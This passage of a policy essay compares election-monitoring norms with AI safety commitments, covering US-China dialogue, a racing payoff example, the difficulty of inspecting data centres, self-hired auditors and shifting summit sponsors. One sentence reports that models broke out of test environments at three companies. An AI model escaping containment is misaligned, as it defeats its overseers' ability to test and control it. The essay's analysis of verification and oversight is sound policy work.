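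Governments may need no reward for keeping AI safety commitments if they fear the technology themselves. A Russian official who commissions fake news sites faces little danger if the campaign goes wrong, whereas a government that loses control of a powerful AI system would be among the first harmed. The Bletchley Declaration, which China and the United States both signed, mentions the risk of losing control. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the two countries "need to work together" to develop AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai calls the long-term prospects for this cooperation promising.

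How far fear restrains a government depends on how it weighs the danger against the advantage of being ahead. Suppose a country that races gains 10 points and its rival loses 10, and each country that races adds some chance of a disaster in which both lose 100. If the added chance is 5%, racing gains a country 10 points and adds 5 in expected losses, so each races whatever the other does. Their advantages cancel out and each has an expected loss of 10, whereas neither would lose anything if both held back. A pledge could help them here, but each would still gain 5 points by secretly breaking it. If the added chance is above 10%, the expected losses from racing exceed the gain, so fear alone is enough to hold both back.

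American statements in 2026 suggest that Washington puts a high value on its lead in AI. Bessent said that keeping it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. When Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Within a week of the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported a further refusal to cooperate. China's wording also puts progress alongside safety, with its government calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) accepted that the two countries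 share the risk but warned that competition looms over any cooperation.

### What an inspector could see

Observers reduced fraud at the polling stations they could enter, but in Moldova they had to rely on police and journalists for most of what they knew about the covert campaign. Monitoring AI development is more promising than monitoring a troll farm. Training one of the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, usually in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph these buildings, and power companies and chip suppliers know where they are. There are also few developers, so a much smaller team than the one that observed Moldova's 2025 election could visit every company that signed the White House accord.

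The arms-control precedent is only partly encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union could keep to the unratified SALT II treaty partly because each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. AI data centres are harder to monitor from outside. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a satellite photograph doesn't show which they are doing or whether anyone has tested the new model. Checking either requires access to the chips' activity, the staff and the model.

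Scientists have asked for this kind of access. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), by a group of Western and Chinese researchers, calls for independent audits and research into ways of verifying safety claims. Advocates of an international agreement to hold off on superintelligence concede that inspections could leak sensitive information and that America would give up its technological lead. Companies would worry about rivals learning their methods, and governments would worry about rivals stealing the models.

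Secrecy already limits what the public can learn about AI inspections in the United States. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Unlike election observers, these evaluators can examine the product before the event. But the administration did not publish the voluntary framework for its reviews of frontier models, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to release it. Without the framework, outsiders cannot judge what the officials test or what they do when a model fails.

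Military systems are the hardest to inspect. Neither the United States nor China will show the other how its nuclear command works, and a human who approves whatever a computer recommends may look the same from outside as a human in control. The Lima and Shenzhen promises therefore resemble the promises about covert campaigns, where neither side could check whether the other complied.

### Moving the work, or moving the rule

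In Ghana some of the fraud moved to polling stations without observers, and Storm-1516 moved its writing to AI models on private servers. Frontier AI training should be harder to move because it needs giant data centres. A norm that covered the main computing sites and the few chipmakers would leave few places to hide it.

There is already some evidence of displacement. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and the new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Chinese developers had been able to use such chips by signing a rental contract abroad, without moving their own facilities. Those export rules were binding and carried penalties, and a voluntary limit would be easier to avoid. Developers can also learn to get more from the same number of chips, which would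 let them build strong models at smaller, less conspicuous sites.

Displacement can also involve companies that never sign. If the six signatories of the White House accord spend months on testing, a competitor outside it can use the time to catch up. Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch at which the executives agreed to it. DeepSeek has not signed either. Because there are few developers, a handful of extra signatures would cover most of those still outside the accord, but some would have to come from China.

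AI companies can simply rewrite the standard, whereas a government cannot amend the election observers' Declaration of Principles the month before a vote. A company writes its own safety policy, sets its own danger thresholds, and can raise them as its models approach them. The AI Safety Index's reviewers called what four companies had done "moving the goalposts". California's SB 53 makes such changes more visible by requiring companies to publish their reasons for substantial ones, but it does not forbid them.

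### Auditors chosen by the companies

Azerbaijan and other governments found lenient monitors to praise their elections, and the external audits under the White House accord have a similar weakness. Reputable observers refuse the host government's money, but under the accord each company hires its own auditor and has an incentive to choose a lenient one.

The companies also helped write the rules. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought of the accord and circulated the draft, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape it. The companies' involvement is not a fault in itself, since they know their systems better than anyone else, but it helps explain why Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's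 terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

There are reasons to expect better from AI auditors than from the worst election monitors. Nobody can rerun an election to check a monitor's verdict, but a model stays available, so a second evaluator can repeat a test and expose an auditor who missed something obvious. The government centre that tests early versions could also compare its results with those of the hired auditors. Accountants, too, depend on fees from the companies they audit, but they remain useful partly because they can lose their licences or be sued for a false report, whereas AI auditors have no comparable licence to lose.

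However, repeating a test requires the same access the first auditor had, and a company can refuse to grant it. The public version of a model may also differ from the one staff use internally. If the auditor's report stays with the board committee, outsiders will know that an audit took place but not what it found, like voters who hear that observers attended an election but never see their report, as happens with the Southern African Development Community's missions.

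### When a sponsor leaves

Cooperation against covert campaigns shrank after Twitter got a new owner and the United States a new administration, and the AI summits also changed sponsors. Britain hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park, which focused mainly on safety, but later declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, as did the United States. MeriTalk contrasts Bletchley's focus on safety with New Delhi's emphasis on industry-led measures. The summits survived because different countries took turns hosting them, but each host could change their purpose.

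The companies meant the 2023 White House commitments to last until regulation replaced them, so the commitments did not formally depend on the Biden administration. That administration had promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but its successor had no interest in doing so. The retreat from the pause commitments came after the change of president, though competition between the companies explains it at least as well.

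The idea of outside testing returned under a president who had opposed his predecessor's approach to AI. Four of the seven original companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) signed again in 2026, and the new accord describes audit procedures in more detail than the old one. One explanation is that the danger had become harder to ignore after models broke out of test environments at three of the signatories. AI accidents give each new government a fresh reason to want some controls. Election norms rarely get this kind of help, because the sponsor of a successful covert campaign has no reason to regret it.

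The new accord also depends on Trump and a few executives. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that he compared the document to a constitution, but a later president could stop holding the meetings, and any of the six companies could withdraw. The state laws are harder to abandon. New York's takes effect the day after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors, and it will bind developers whoever is president unless Congress or a court overrides it.
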